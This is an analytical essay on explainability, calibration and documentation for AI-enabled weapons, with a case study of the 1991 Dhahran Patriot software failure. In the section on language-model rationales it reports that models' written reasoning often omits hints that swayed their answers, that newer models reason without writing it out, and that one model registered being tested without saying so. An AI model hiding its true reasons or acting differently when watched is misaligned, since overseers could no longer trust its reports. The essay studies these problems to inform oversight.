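A neural network that classifies images turns each picture into numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic that use millions of adjustable weights, and produces a score for each type of object. Engineers choose the training data and procedure, and training determines the weights. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), developers almost never understand the mechanisms that training produces.

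 Printing out the weights would not help an operator, because a single weight rarely corresponds to anything as recognisable as "has a turret".

An explanation of a neural network's output is a second calculation about the one that produced the output. An operator might see it as a heat map, a set of similar past images, a confidence score or a written rationale.

### Heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of an image that contributed most to the label. Some methods of making the map alter parts of the image and record how the network's output changes. Others trace the output back, layer by layer, to the pixels. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that correctly recognised a train. The map highlighted the lines beneath the train, which suggests that the network was relying on rails. In a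 picture that the network wrongly labelled a train, the map highlighted edges that looked like rails.

If a targeting network had learned to recognise missile launchers by the tyre tracks around them, an engineer might catch the mistake with a heat map before anyone used the weapon.

The heat map shows which parts of the image the network used, but not how it used them. Wood repeats an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which two heat maps of the same dog look very similar, although one shows the evidence that the animal is a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it is a transverse flute. Similarly, if a network labelled an ambulance an armoured vehicle, the map might just highlight the ambulance, and an operator could easily take that as confirmation of the label.

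*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 studies of how heat maps affect people's performance. Of the 47 that included a comparison without maps, 55 percent found some benefit, 30 percent some harm and 70 percent no effect on at least one measure. These figures overlap because many studies reported more than one result. The task explained much of the variation. Maps were fairly good at helping people notice that a network was biased, for example because it relied on the background, but they rarely helped people classify the image itself. In the study closest to a weapon operator's job, maps did not make experts more accurate at classifying sonar images of mines.

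When people classified images, maps helped only if the network was already right. In one medical study, maps improved diagnosis when patients had the disease, but led doctors to see disease in healthy patients. Maps also did little to reveal errors on images unlike the training data, because people tended to ignore the map and go by the label. In another study, people judged ages from faces equally well with normal and distorted maps, so they probably got little from either.

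Most of the studies used laypeople and everyday pictures, so trained crews might do better. But even a faithful heat map may not help an operator predict what the network will do next. Alqaraawi and colleagues asked 64 people whether a network would recognise a cat or horse in each of 14 new pictures. Those who had studied heat maps of earlier pictures were right 60.7 percent of the time, compared with 55.1 percent for those who had not and 50 percent expected from guessing.

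### Similar past examples

Everyone in that experiment also saw 12 training images with each new image. Showing such images is itself a method of explanation. The network represents every image as a list of numbers, and software finds the training images whose lists are closest to the new image's. Of the 12, the network had classified six correctly, missed the animal in three and detected one that was not there in three. A weapon operator might similarly learn that the network had mistaken several lorries like this one for launchers.

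In most of the comparisons Müller reviewed, heat maps were less useful than similar examples or typical members of a class. Heat maps worked better when combined with information about what the network had detected. However, the people given 12 examples and no maps did barely better than chance, and looking at 12 pictures for one second each would take all the time a destroyer captain has to decide.

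Examples can also mislead because the network itself determines which images count as similar. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a classifier on wolves in snow and huskies without snow. Given a husky in snow, such a classifier might retrieve images of wolves in snow, which would make its wrong answer look well supported.

### Confidence scores

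A confidence score is much quicker to read, but harder to interpret than it looks. Puscas considers a display that shows an 87 percent probability that something is a legitimate target. She asks whether that is enough to attack, what the other 13 percent means, and whether the screen should show certainty or uncertainty.

The number may not even be a probability. The network that Alqaraawi and colleagues used gave each type of object a score between 0 and 1. They set a separate threshold for each type, so a score of 0.6 could count as a detection for a horse but not for a cat.

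To treat a score as a probability, an operator needs it to be well calibrated, like the confidence labels in the vehicle experiment. Testers can check this by collecting 1,000 outputs with a stated confidence of 90 percent. If 900 are right, the system is calibrated at that level. If only 700 are right, it is overconfident by 20 points. Testers can repeat this for each band of confidence and average the gaps:

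**calibration error = sum over all bands of (share of outputs in the band × gap between stated confidence and share correct)**

Engineers can often reduce this error by rescaling the scores. But calibration describes groups of outputs, so it cannot show which of the 1,000 labels are wrong. A well-calibrated system can also be useless. If 2 percent of tracks are hostile, software that gives every track a 2 percent chance of being hostile is perfectly calibrated, but its scores do not help an operator distinguish a missile from an airliner.

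### Distribution shift, camouflage and decoys

A model that is well calibrated in testing may be poorly calibrated in combat because of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which it was trained or tested and those in which it is used. Wood points out that training cannot cover every object from every angle and in every kind of weather. A model's confidence score does not necessarily fall when an object is unfamiliar. Many classifiers divide 100 percent among the types of object they were trained to recognise, so one trained only on tanks, lorries and artillery must label a combine harvester as one of these, and may do so with high confidence.

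Camouflage and decoys are shifts that an enemy creates on purpose. Camouflage hides the features the network relies on, so the network may miss a launcher or confidently label it a lorry. A decoy imitates those features, so if an inflatable tank looks enough like the tanks in the training data, the confidence score will be high, the heat map may highlight the turret, and the closest past examples will be real tanks. All three explanations could be faithful, and the operator would still be wrong about the target. To recognise the decoy, the operator would need other evidence, such as whether the tank gives off heat or has ever moved.

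### Why 95 percent accuracy can mean 28 percent

A confidence score can become badly wrong when the share of hostile objects changes, even if the objects look exactly as they did in testing. Suppose that 2 percent of tracks are hostile and a classifier is right 95 percent of the time on both hostile and non-hostile tracks. Out of 1,000 tracks, 20 are hostile, and the classifier correctly labels 19 of them. It also wrongly labels 49 of the other 980 as hostile, so only 19 of its 68 "hostile" labels, or about 28 percent, are correct.

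**share of hostile labels that are correct = correct hostile labels ÷ (correct hostile labels + false hostile labels)**

| Share of tracks that are hostile | "Hostile" labels per 1,000 tracks | Correct labels | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | about 52 | about 2 | 4% |
| 2% | 68 | 19 | 28% |
| 10% | 140 | 95 | 68% |
| 50% | 500 | 475 | 95% |

The classifier is equally accurate in every row. If engineers calibrated it on a test set that was half hostile, it could show "95 percent" beside each hostile label. That figure would be correct in testing, but if the classifier showed it in service, where only 2 percent of tracks were hostile, the correct figure would be 28 percent. For 95 percent of its hostile labels to be correct at that rate, the classifier could mislabel only one of the 980 other tracks as hostile, instead of 49.

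Engineers can correct the displayed figure if they know the share of hostile tracks. That share is an intelligence estimate, and it could change within minutes when a raid begins. An accuracy figure in a manual therefore means little to a crew without a table like this one or a rough estimate of the current threat.

Independent evidence helps much more than a better explanation of the same label. Before classification, the odds that a track is hostile are 1 to 49. A hostile label is 19 times as likely for a hostile track as for any other, so it raises the odds to 19 to 49. If a second, equally accurate sensor also indicates a hostile track, and its errors are independent of the first sensor's, the odds rise to 361 to 49, a probability of 88 percent. If both sensors fail for the same reason, the second adds little, as with the Patriot crew's repeated IFF query.

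### Written reasons from a language model

Target-proposal software could also have a language model write out its reasons, but as *Position* (2026) notes, nothing guarantees that a model's written reasoning matches the process behind its decision. The model might justify proposing a building as a command post by citing "antennas on the roof, a guarded entrance and vehicles arriving at night". A reviewer could read that in a few seconds, and it would look like a human analyst's work, whether or not those features led to the proposal.

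Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer by changing the reasoning or the question. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes several such tests. In one, researchers insert a mistake into the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model may not have been relying on that reasoning. In another, they add something to the question that pushes the model toward a particular answer, then check whether its reasoning mentions the addition.

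In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 498 multiple-choice questions with planted hints. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model's written reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence between 39.7 and 89.9 percent of the time, depending on the model. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues had reported rates of 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

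These percentages depend heavily on who or what judges the answers. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young used three automated judges, which rated 69.7, 74.4 and 82.6 percent of the same 10,276 answers as faithful. The ratings differed most for hints that appealed to a person's opinion, such as a professor's suggested answer. One judge rated 97 percent of these cases as faithful, but a stricter one, which checked whether the reasoning treated the hint as a reason for the answer, rated 54 percent that way.

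This kind of hint is especially dangerous in targeting. Suppose an officer tells the software that a building is probably a headquarters, and the model classifies it as one but lists only the building's antennas as evidence. A reviewer would think the officer and the model had reached the same conclusion independently, when the model's output may have been based on the officer's hint.

Which text the reviewer sees also matters. Using a keyword count, Young found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the models' intermediate reasoning but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. A display that showed only the final answer would omit most of these acknowledgments.

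Multiple-choice questions with planted hints are very different from military intelligence, and even imperfect written reasoning can help reviewers spot problems. But newer models may reveal less. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

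A reviewer can still use a written rationale as a list of claims to check. If it mentions antennas on a roof, for example, the reviewer can check that they are there, even if they didn't influence the model. But the reviewer can't assume that the list includes everything that mattered.

### Reading the network directly

Interpretability researchers try to avoid these problems by studying a network's internal workings. Anthropic's team long aimed to explain those workings fully, but Lindsey writes that during 2026 it shifted much of its effort to research that could help with safety immediately or within 18 months. One reason is concern that developers will catch fewer problems by reading what models write. Smith and colleagues report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier.

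One newer approach translates a model's internal activity into English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe the activity and another to reconstruct it from the description. The method helped Anthropic find that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes registered, without saying so, that it was being tested. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, warns that the descriptions can contain false claims and need independent checks. An auditor can make those checks before a system enters service, but a crew under attack has no time for them.

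Some researchers still hope to understand networks in detail. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 2026 essay from the AI company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread some of the best-known evidence that networks are too tangled to understand. One neuron in an early image classifier responded to both cats and cars for no apparent reason. Cammarata concludes that it was detecting a V shape common to both. He also reports that after ordinary improvements to the network's design, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret.

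*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, gives two sceptical responses. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, said that people understand less than 0.01 percent of a leading model's workings. Hilton's figure may be too pessimistic for weapons, since an image classifier on a missile is far smaller than a leading language model. If Cammarata is right, engineers could inspect such a classifier much more thoroughly before approving it. Somebody would still need to condense what is known about thousands of neurons into a warning short enough for the operator to read.

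### Are explanations mainly for engineers?

Wood argues that explanations help designers train a system and investigators work out why it went wrong, but offer much less to the people using it in combat. Nobody is there to read them when a weapon operates unsupervised. For a supervising operator, a short explanation may leave out the factor that matters, and a full one may take too long to read and require an engineer's training to understand.

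Wood also worries that explanations could do harm by becoming a formality. Commanders might assume that anyone who can read them can run the system, and cut back on training. He would rather have operators work with one particular system for a long time, as a handler does with a military dog. He can tell apart six kinds of sniffing by his own dog, Buddy, and doubts that a written description would let a stranger do the same. Handlers cannot know what a dog is thinking, but they learn when it is likely to misbehave.

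Müller's review supports much of this. It found heat maps most useful for finding faults in a network, which engineers do, and least useful for judging an image, which operators do. Wood is also right that an overly opaque computer was not the reason USS Vincennes shot down an airliner.

The dog comparison is weaker where feedback is rare. Buddy's owner sees him sniff every day and soon finds out what he was after. A missile crew may never see its classifier make a real mistake until one kills someone, so the crew has to learn how it behaves from realistic exercises that include errors. Wood also assumes that militaries acting in good faith will set their systems to avoid false targets, even if that means missing real ones. Patriot's broad criteria instead risked false targets to avoid missing real ones. Those criteria were rules, and Wood considers rules simple enough that explaining them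 hardly matters, but the crew would have benefited from a plain account of what the criteria covered.

### The case for models people can read

In a 2019 paper, Rudin drew a different conclusion from the failures of heat maps. She argued that people making high-stakes decisions should stop trying to explain opaque models and instead use models that are interpretable from the start, such as short lists of rules or simple scoring systems. She reasoned that a separate explanation cannot be completely faithful, because one that was would do everything the original model does and could replace it.

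The usual objection to interpretable models is that they perform worse than opaque ones. Puscas describes them as far less powerful, while Rudin maintains that they often do just as well when the data consist of a few meaningful measurements. For weapons, whether they perform worse probably depends on the sensor. A radar track has a speed, height, heading and IFF status, which suit an interpretable model, but a camera image has hundreds of thousands of pixels, which are hard to write rules for.

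A small loss of accuracy could be worth accepting for a classifier whose criteria people can read. In the earlier example, an interpretable classifier that was right 94 percent of the time instead of 95 would produce about 59 false alarms per 1,000 tracks instead of 49, and would miss slightly more hostile tracks. A military could justify this if readable criteria let crews or engineers remove more than ten false alarms per 1,000 tracks without rejecting more real threats. Since explanations rarely help people reject bad advice under time pressure, most of that reduction would probably have to come from engineers correcting bad criteria in advance.

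Some advocates go further and treat explanation as a condition of lawful use. The Red Cross's proposed ban would cover weapons whose effects people cannot explain, and Wood notes that the law of war already requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt. On this view, a reviewer needs reasons that someone can check and challenge, because a score alone does not settle the doubt, especially if it comes from software that ranks people by their phone use and contacts.

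Like the duty to take feasible precautions, that argument is much stronger for a planned strike on people than for defending a ship against an incoming missile. Even for planned strikes, a legal duty to provide an explanation could backfire if any plausible paragraph satisfied it. Puscas also warns that if a system appears fully transparent, the operator who approved its output may take all the blame for a mistake. That would be especially unfair if the explanation had left out what drove the recommendation.

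## Can weapon documentation stay accurate while software and enemies change?

A record of a weapon's limits is accurate only for the software version and conditions that engineers tested. Militaries now want to replace AI software within weeks, and enemies keep looking for ways to defeat it, so a crew can follow its manual and still be wrong about the weapon's limits. A short warning can be updated quickly enough to reflect these changes, but updating a full set of records usually takes too long.

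### Six records and their readers

An AI-enabled weapon should carry six kinds of record.

| Record | What it should contain | Main readers | What makes it out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data record | where the training images or signals came from, who labelled them, and what they leave out | engineers | retraining |
| Model card | purpose, test results for each condition, known limits | engineers, lawyers, commanders | a new model version |
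| Test report | the conditions, results and errors of each trial | engineers, purchasing officials | new software or new enemy equipment |
| Configuration list | the exact software, sensors and settings on each weapon | maintenance staff | updates, repairs, local changes |
| Operator manual | modes, procedures and normal behaviour | operators, instructors | changed controls or behaviour |
| Known-fault notice | one fault, when it occurs, and what to do about it | operators | a fix, or a new fault |

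The other five depend on the configuration list. If a crew doesn't know which version its weapon is running, it can't tell which model card or fault notice applies.

A model card is useful only if it reports accuracy separately for each operating condition. Suppose a classifier is right on 94 percent of 1,000 test images, 900 taken by day and 100 at night. It could be right on 97 percent of the day images and only 67 percent of the night images. A crew on night watch needs the night figure, which the overall score does not show.

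Several people must act on a fault found in testing before the finding helps a crew. A tester records the fault, and the programme office that manages the weapon decides whether to fix it. If the fix will take time, someone writes a notice with a workaround and sends it to every unit running the affected version. Instructors then build the fault into exercises, and each crew tells the next one at handover. If each of these six steps works 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, the warning gets through all six only 53 percent of the time.

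Before 2003, the findings about Patriot's misclassifications did not get past the early steps. The later steps can fail too. Hawley and Mares (2007) report in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* that the unit preparing for the Army's 2006 test of new Patriot software completed its training events, but individuals and crews did not meet their performance objectives. Attendance records would have hidden this shortfall, because they would have shown the training going to plan.

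### Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 Americans. A Patriot battery assigned to protect the nearby air base did not engage it. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), attributes the failure to a software fault. The Army had known about the fault for two weeks.

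When Patriot's radar detected something that looked like a Scud, the software predicted where the object would be next and examined only that part of the sky, called the range gate. Finding the object there confirmed that it was a Scud. The prediction depended on the object's speed and the time since the last detection.

Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. To turn the count into seconds, the computer multiplied it by 0.1, but binary arithmetic cannot express 0.1 exactly, and the computer cut the number off after 24 bits. The University of Toronto's *Two disasters caused by computer arithmetic errors* puts the resulting error at about 0.000000095 seconds for each tick of the clock. In 100 hours the clock ticks 3.6 million times:

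**clock error = 0.000000095 × 3,600,000 ≈ 0.34 seconds**

**shift in the range gate = clock error × missile speed**

A third of a second matters when the target is a ballistic missile. GAO's table of shifts implies a speed of about 2,000 metres per second, which puts the gate 687 metres out of place after 100 hours. (GAO's text gives the Scud a lower speed, 3,750 miles an hour, which would make the shift about 575 metres.)

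| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift (metres) | Shift as a share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50%, tracking fails |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 180% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

The last column extends a single measurement, the 20 percent shift after eight hours, in proportion to time.

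The arithmetic doesn't fully explain the failure, because tracking uses the difference between two clock readings. If both readings are wrong by the same proportion, nearly all of the error cancels. Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* explains why it didn't. To cope with fast ballistic missiles, programmers had added a routine that converted clock time more accurately, but they missed some of the roughly half a dozen places in the program that needed it. The software then subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, so an error that had nearly cancelled before the update now remained in full.

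The dates in GAO's account show how the warning fell short:

- On 11 February, the Patriot Project Office in Alabama received Israeli data showing the 20 percent shift after eight hours.
- On 16 February, it released corrected software.
- On 21 February, it sent users a message that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, and that a software change was on its way. The message did not say how long was very long.
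- On 25 February, the Scud hit the barracks. The battery had been running for over 100 hours.
- On 26 February, the corrected software reached Dhahran.

The missing limit on running time was easy to calculate. The shift was 20 percent after eight hours, or 2.5 percent an hour, and Patriot would lose a Scud once the shift reached 50 percent, so the limit was 20 hours. The Project Office had the data but did not do the calculation. Officials assumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target, so they did not think users needed more detailed guidance.

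A useful notice would have been shorter than the one they sent: "Restart every 8 hours. After 20 hours the radar will lose Scuds." Restarting took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero, so three restarts a day would have left the battery blind for at most four and a half minutes, or 0.3 percent of the day. The battery must have been switched on by 21 February, the day of the message, so a crew that promptly received a figure in hours could have acted on it with days to spare.

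The software reached Dhahran ten days after its release because the Army had to arrange air and ground transport in wartime. A message can travel much faster, and a crew can use a warning while it waits for the fix. This is the strongest reason to treat fault notices separately from software updates.

Patriot's design history could also have prompted the question. Its designers expected it to fight Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound, and to stay in one place for only a few hours. In Saudi Arabia, it operated from permanent positions against missiles flying at about five times the speed of sound. A modern model card would state the intended use, and anyone who compared it with the deployment would have seen that both conditions had changed.

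It's less certain that a correct notice would have saved the soldiers. Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriot could hit Scuds at all. Still, the battery could not stop a missile that its software was not tracking.

### Why the developers did not know

The Project Office's assumption about running times was wrong because its staff did not know how crews in Saudi Arabia used Patriot. The system had no built-in data recorder. External recorders existed, but American commanders did not use them because they feared the recorders would shut the system down unexpectedly. The Army learned about the drift because Israeli commanders did use them.

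Ding argues in *Machine Failing* that this kind of distance between developers and users is a common cause of military accidents. Armed forces have usually bought software under the waterfall model, a fixed sequence in which they write the requirements, contractors design and build the system, and operators try it only near the end. By the time operators find a problem, changing the basic design is slow and expensive. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps that attributed 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions to the concept stage, before any operator had used the product.

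The crew of USS Vincennes thought that a climbing airliner was descending. Their Aegis display did not show whether an aircraft's altitude was rising or falling. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships in Vietnam, had wanted to include that indicator in the mid-1970s and says he ended up screaming at his boss about it. He also recalls that the Navy reviewed the written requirements in a single meeting of a few hours. Without the indicator, the crew had to subtract successive altitude readings during the engagement, and no manual could have done that for them.

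Poor documentation can also lead to bad habits among crews. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. According to Ding, investigators criticised the technical documentation of the ship's navigation system. The captain had become used to running the system in a backup mode that removed built-in safeguards, partly because he could not understand some of its automated functions. Crew members ignored fault warnings because the display was hard to interpret.

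Ding's reading of Dhahran is a little harsh. He writes that the fix was not a priority because specialists discounted the possibility of long running times. But GAO's dates show that the Project Office released corrected software within five days of receiving the Israeli data, which is quick, and GAO attributes the rest of the delay to transport. The vague warning does fit his argument, because people who had watched a battery at work in Saudi Arabia are unlikely to have assumed that crews switched it off every few hours.

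Ding also has to rely on cases where something went badly wrong, apart from one success he includes for contrast. Plenty of waterfall software has presumably worked without an accident, so his cases are better evidence of how the method can cause harm than of how often it does.

### What makes a record go out of date

During the Gulf War, the Army modified Patriot's software six times. AI developers could easily exceed that pace. In its January AI strategy, the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, ordered officials to make it possible to deploy vendors' latest models within 30 days of public release, and made this a main criterion for buying models. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) contrasts this target with the 18 months Microsoft needed to bring GPT-4 to the government's top-secret cloud.

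The target concerns commercial AI models, so it affects planning and target-proposal software much more than the classifier inside a missile. One of the strategy's projects is to build AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A reviewer who has spent months learning where one model tends to go wrong may find that its replacement makes different mistakes.

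The department's strategy lists test, evaluation and certification among the "blockers" that officials should eliminate where they hold up rapid fielding, and it creates a board that meets monthly and can waive non-statutory requirements. It also requires measurements of how quickly and widely the military adopts AI and how AI affects missions. It does not require any measurement of how well the documentation matches the model in use, so officials judged on speed will probably let the documentation fall out of date first.

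Changes from retraining on battlefield data are harder to notice because the screen and controls stay the same. If engineers retrain a classifier on footage of a new decoy, its overall accuracy might rise from 90 to 93 percent while its errors on ambulances double, because the footage contained few ambulances. The labels may also be unreliable. If a crew mistook a decoy for a tank and nobody corrected the log, the model would be trained to make the same mistake.

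Units also make their own changes, such as adjusting thresholds, swapping cameras or, like the Patriot units in 2003, running the weapon in a way its designers never planned. Even a sensible change can invalidate a test result. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, adds that commercial off-the-shelf tools of the kind used in Ukraine may never have been adequately tested for defence use. There may therefore be no military test report to keep up to date.

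Enemy action can make a weapon's documentation outdated even when the software stays the same. A test report might correctly state that a drone's classifier recognised 92 percent of armoured vehicles in May. If the other side starts covering its vehicles with netting in June, the figure is no longer much use to the pilot. A configuration list would not show the change, so someone has to compare recent results with the report, which requires recordings from the field, as it did in 1991.

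Several versions are usually in service at once. The Army had a corrected Patriot program from 16 February, but batteries were still running the old one until the new software arrived. A notice that a fault is "fixed in the latest version" is dangerous during such a period unless crews can see which version they have. A version number in the corner of the display would let them check in a second.

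### Why 312 records a year may not be enough

A small invented example shows how quickly the work grows. A military uses one AI classifier with four kinds of sensor in three theatres of war, and the developers release a new version every fortnight. Since a change could affect each sensor and theatre differently, engineers validate a separate record for each combination:

**26 releases × 4 sensors × 3 theatres = 312 validated records a year**

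If each takes one person ten working days, and a person works 220 days a year, this weapon alone needs about 14 people.

More staff would not remove the delay. If crews receive each version on the day of release and the validated record ten days later, the record they hold is out of date for ten days in every fourteen:

**share of time out of date = validation time ÷ time between releases**

If software is updated every two weeks and validation takes ten days, crews lack a record for the version they are using 71 percent of the time. With monthly releases, that share would fall to about a third. If validation took longer than two weeks, crews on the two-week schedule would never have a record for their current version.

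The alternative is to hold each release until its record is ready. The record then always matches the software, but the software is at least ten days old, which may be worse if the release was meant to defeat a new kind of jamming.

Running fewer tests would speed up validation but leave the error rate less certain. If a system makes no errors in *n* independent tests, engineers can be 95 percent confident that its true error rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent therefore takes about 300 error-free tests, or 93,600 a year for all 312 records. Showing that it is below 0.1 percent takes ten times as many. Computers can easily run that many tests on recorded sensor data, but the recordings don't include decoys the enemy has yet to introduce, and engineers can't fly that many real aircraft past a radar.

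Not every release needs a full new record. If a version changes only the colour of a menu, the old test results still hold. But the Patriot programmers had no reason to think that a more accurate clock conversion would make tracking worse, so a change should be tested before it is judged harmless.

### Fewer people to check

In the United States, the armed services test their own weapons, and the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation oversees that work. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over weapons that failed in tests or when soldiers used them. The office also tells Congress and the defence secretary about faults that a service might prefer to play down.

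In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Pentagon's operational testing office. He wrote in his memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. The memorandum limited the office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

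GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 authorised civilian posts at the testing office in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. A letter to Hegseth released by Senator Warren's office (2026) gives a higher starting figure, 126. The number of weapon programmes that the testing office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. On GAO's figures, each civilian post covered about three programmes before the cuts and nearly six just after them. Regaining 15 posts brought this down to just under four, assuming the number of programmes stayed at 173. The load per post is still heavier than before the cuts, even though the office oversees far fewer programmes.

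These averages don't measure expertise. Staff told GAO that they had taken on programmes in fields they did not know, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". The warning is serious because crews can't learn about an undocumented shortfall through any of the six steps. However, staff have an interest in giving that warning, and GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes. GAO also reports that the office lost access to test data for about two months, after the reorganisation stopped work under the contract with the outside institute that stores it.

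Many newer weapons may get no independent oversight. The Pentagon has a faster purchasing route, called the middle tier of acquisition, for prototypes and rapid fielding. According to the letter from Warren's office, which cites GAO, only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts were on the test office's list in February 2026. Staff told GAO they worried that the services could use this route to avoid some operational testing. Software that changes every few weeks would be a natural candidate for this route.

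Congress asked the office to report on how the cuts had affected testing. The office missed the deadline, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The Senate committee's plan to have the office do much of the checking of autonomous weapons would therefore add work to an already stretched unit.

### Secrecy, vendors and allies

An enemy can use a list of a weapon's known faults to defeat it. For example, an enemy who reads that a classifier misses vehicles under wet netting can hide its vehicles that way. Militaries therefore have good reason to restrict notices about such faults, but restriction makes it harder for people who need the notices to see them.

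By the end of July 2026, the test office had removed its annual reports from its public website. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that readers now need a Defense Department access card to read them. An official said that adversaries could use AI to assemble detailed profiles of American vulnerabilities from the reports. AI is very good at combining scattered facts, so the concern is reasonable for new reports, but it is a weak reason to remove old ones that foreign governments have had years to copy. The law also requires the office to give Congress an unclassified version.

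In mid-July, news emerged that the Pentagon was withholding GAO's annual review of the F-35 fighter from the public by declaring the whole report controlled information. This was the first time it had done so in two decades of such reviews, according to *The Bunker* (2026), a newsletter from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO). POGO has since posted the hidden test reports on its own site. It found that they were still on the Pentagon's site on 17 August for anyone with the direct links.

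American crews can still get in with their access cards, so the restriction mostly affects people outside the department, such as researchers, reporters and allied forces. But it could also harm crews indirectly, because public criticism helps get known faults fixed, and a programme manager has less to fear from a report that few people can read.

Vendors can withhold information as well. American procurement rules generally give the government broad rights to the manuals and data needed to operate a system and train people on it, even if a company paid for the development. The government's rights to source code and detailed design data are much weaker, and it normally receives only what it orders in the contract. A military can therefore usually get a manual, but it may be unable to complete a data record, because only the vendor knows what the model was trained on. The January strategy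 addresses part of this by requiring documentation that lets other companies connect their products without the main contractor's help. That documentation is for engineers who integrate software, and it won't give operators the conditions under which a classifier fails.

Sharing information with allies can benefit both sides. Israel's recordings gave the US Army its first evidence of the Patriot drift. But Marijan finds it unclear how open states are willing to be about military AI, even with allies, and notes that too much detail could help someone poison a system's data or interfere with the system. Translation also adds delay. In the fortnightly example, ten days of validation and then three of translation would leave an ally with a current record for one day in every fourteen. A fault notice that gives a number is quick to translate, and the number is less likely to change meaning in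 translation than a phrase like "very long".

### Attempted remedies

The Pentagon's AI office published a responsible-AI toolkit in 2023, with online checklists and tools that take project teams through questions about data, testing and risks. It gives engineers a common list of what to record, which should help when staff leave. The toolkit's standing is now doubtful because the January strategy orders officials to align all existing AI guidance with the new priorities. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth defines responsible AI as "objectively truthful" capabilities used securely and within the law, a definition that a model could meet with no record of where it fails.

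In 2024, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, announced a pilot scheme to accredit image-recognition models against a common standard. Accreditation suits this task because reviewers can score every model on the same labelled images. But a retrained model is a different model, so the original certificate is not evidence of its performance unless someone repeats the tests.

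Generating records automatically is the most promising way to keep documentation current when releases are frequent. The software that builds a new version can also record the data used, run the stored tests, and list every condition in which the results got worse. This could cut the ten days of validation to hours for the parts a computer can check, and engineers would then spend their time on the exceptions. The most valuable output for a crew would be a short list of differences, such as "better against decoys, worse at night below 500 metres."

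Automation also has a weakness, because a stored set of tests covers only what its designers thought of. In the Dhahran case, the automatic record for Patriot would have shown a pass every time if nobody had included a 100-hour run. The Army ran an endurance test only after the war.

No public evidence appears to show that any of these remedies reduces mistakes in combat, or even improves crews' knowledge of their weapons. A military could easily get some of that evidence by issuing a fault notice, waiting a week, and asking a sample of operators what the fault is and what they should do about it.

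### When a late record is worth accepting

Fast updates can save lives, as in Ding's one successful case. In August 2021, the US Air Force used planning software to schedule flights out of Kabul as the Taliban took over. The evacuation involved 2,627 flights and more than 120,000 people, far more traffic than the software's developers had planned for, and the software began to fail. The developers, an Air Force unit called Kessel Run, made several fixes within 12 hours. They tried each change first on a separate copy of the system while liaison officers passed on what users needed. It would have made no sense to delay the fixes until a complete set of revised documents was ready.

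Ding is cautious about generalizing from this case. It was one mission, and a mistake might have left an aircraft without a refuelling tanker, which is serious but often recoverable. He doubts that continuous updating suits systems such as nuclear command and control. Weapon software can also fail in ways that are harder to notice. Users of scheduling software notice at once and complain when it fails to load, but the screen looks normal when a classifier starts to mistake one kind of civilian truck for a launcher.

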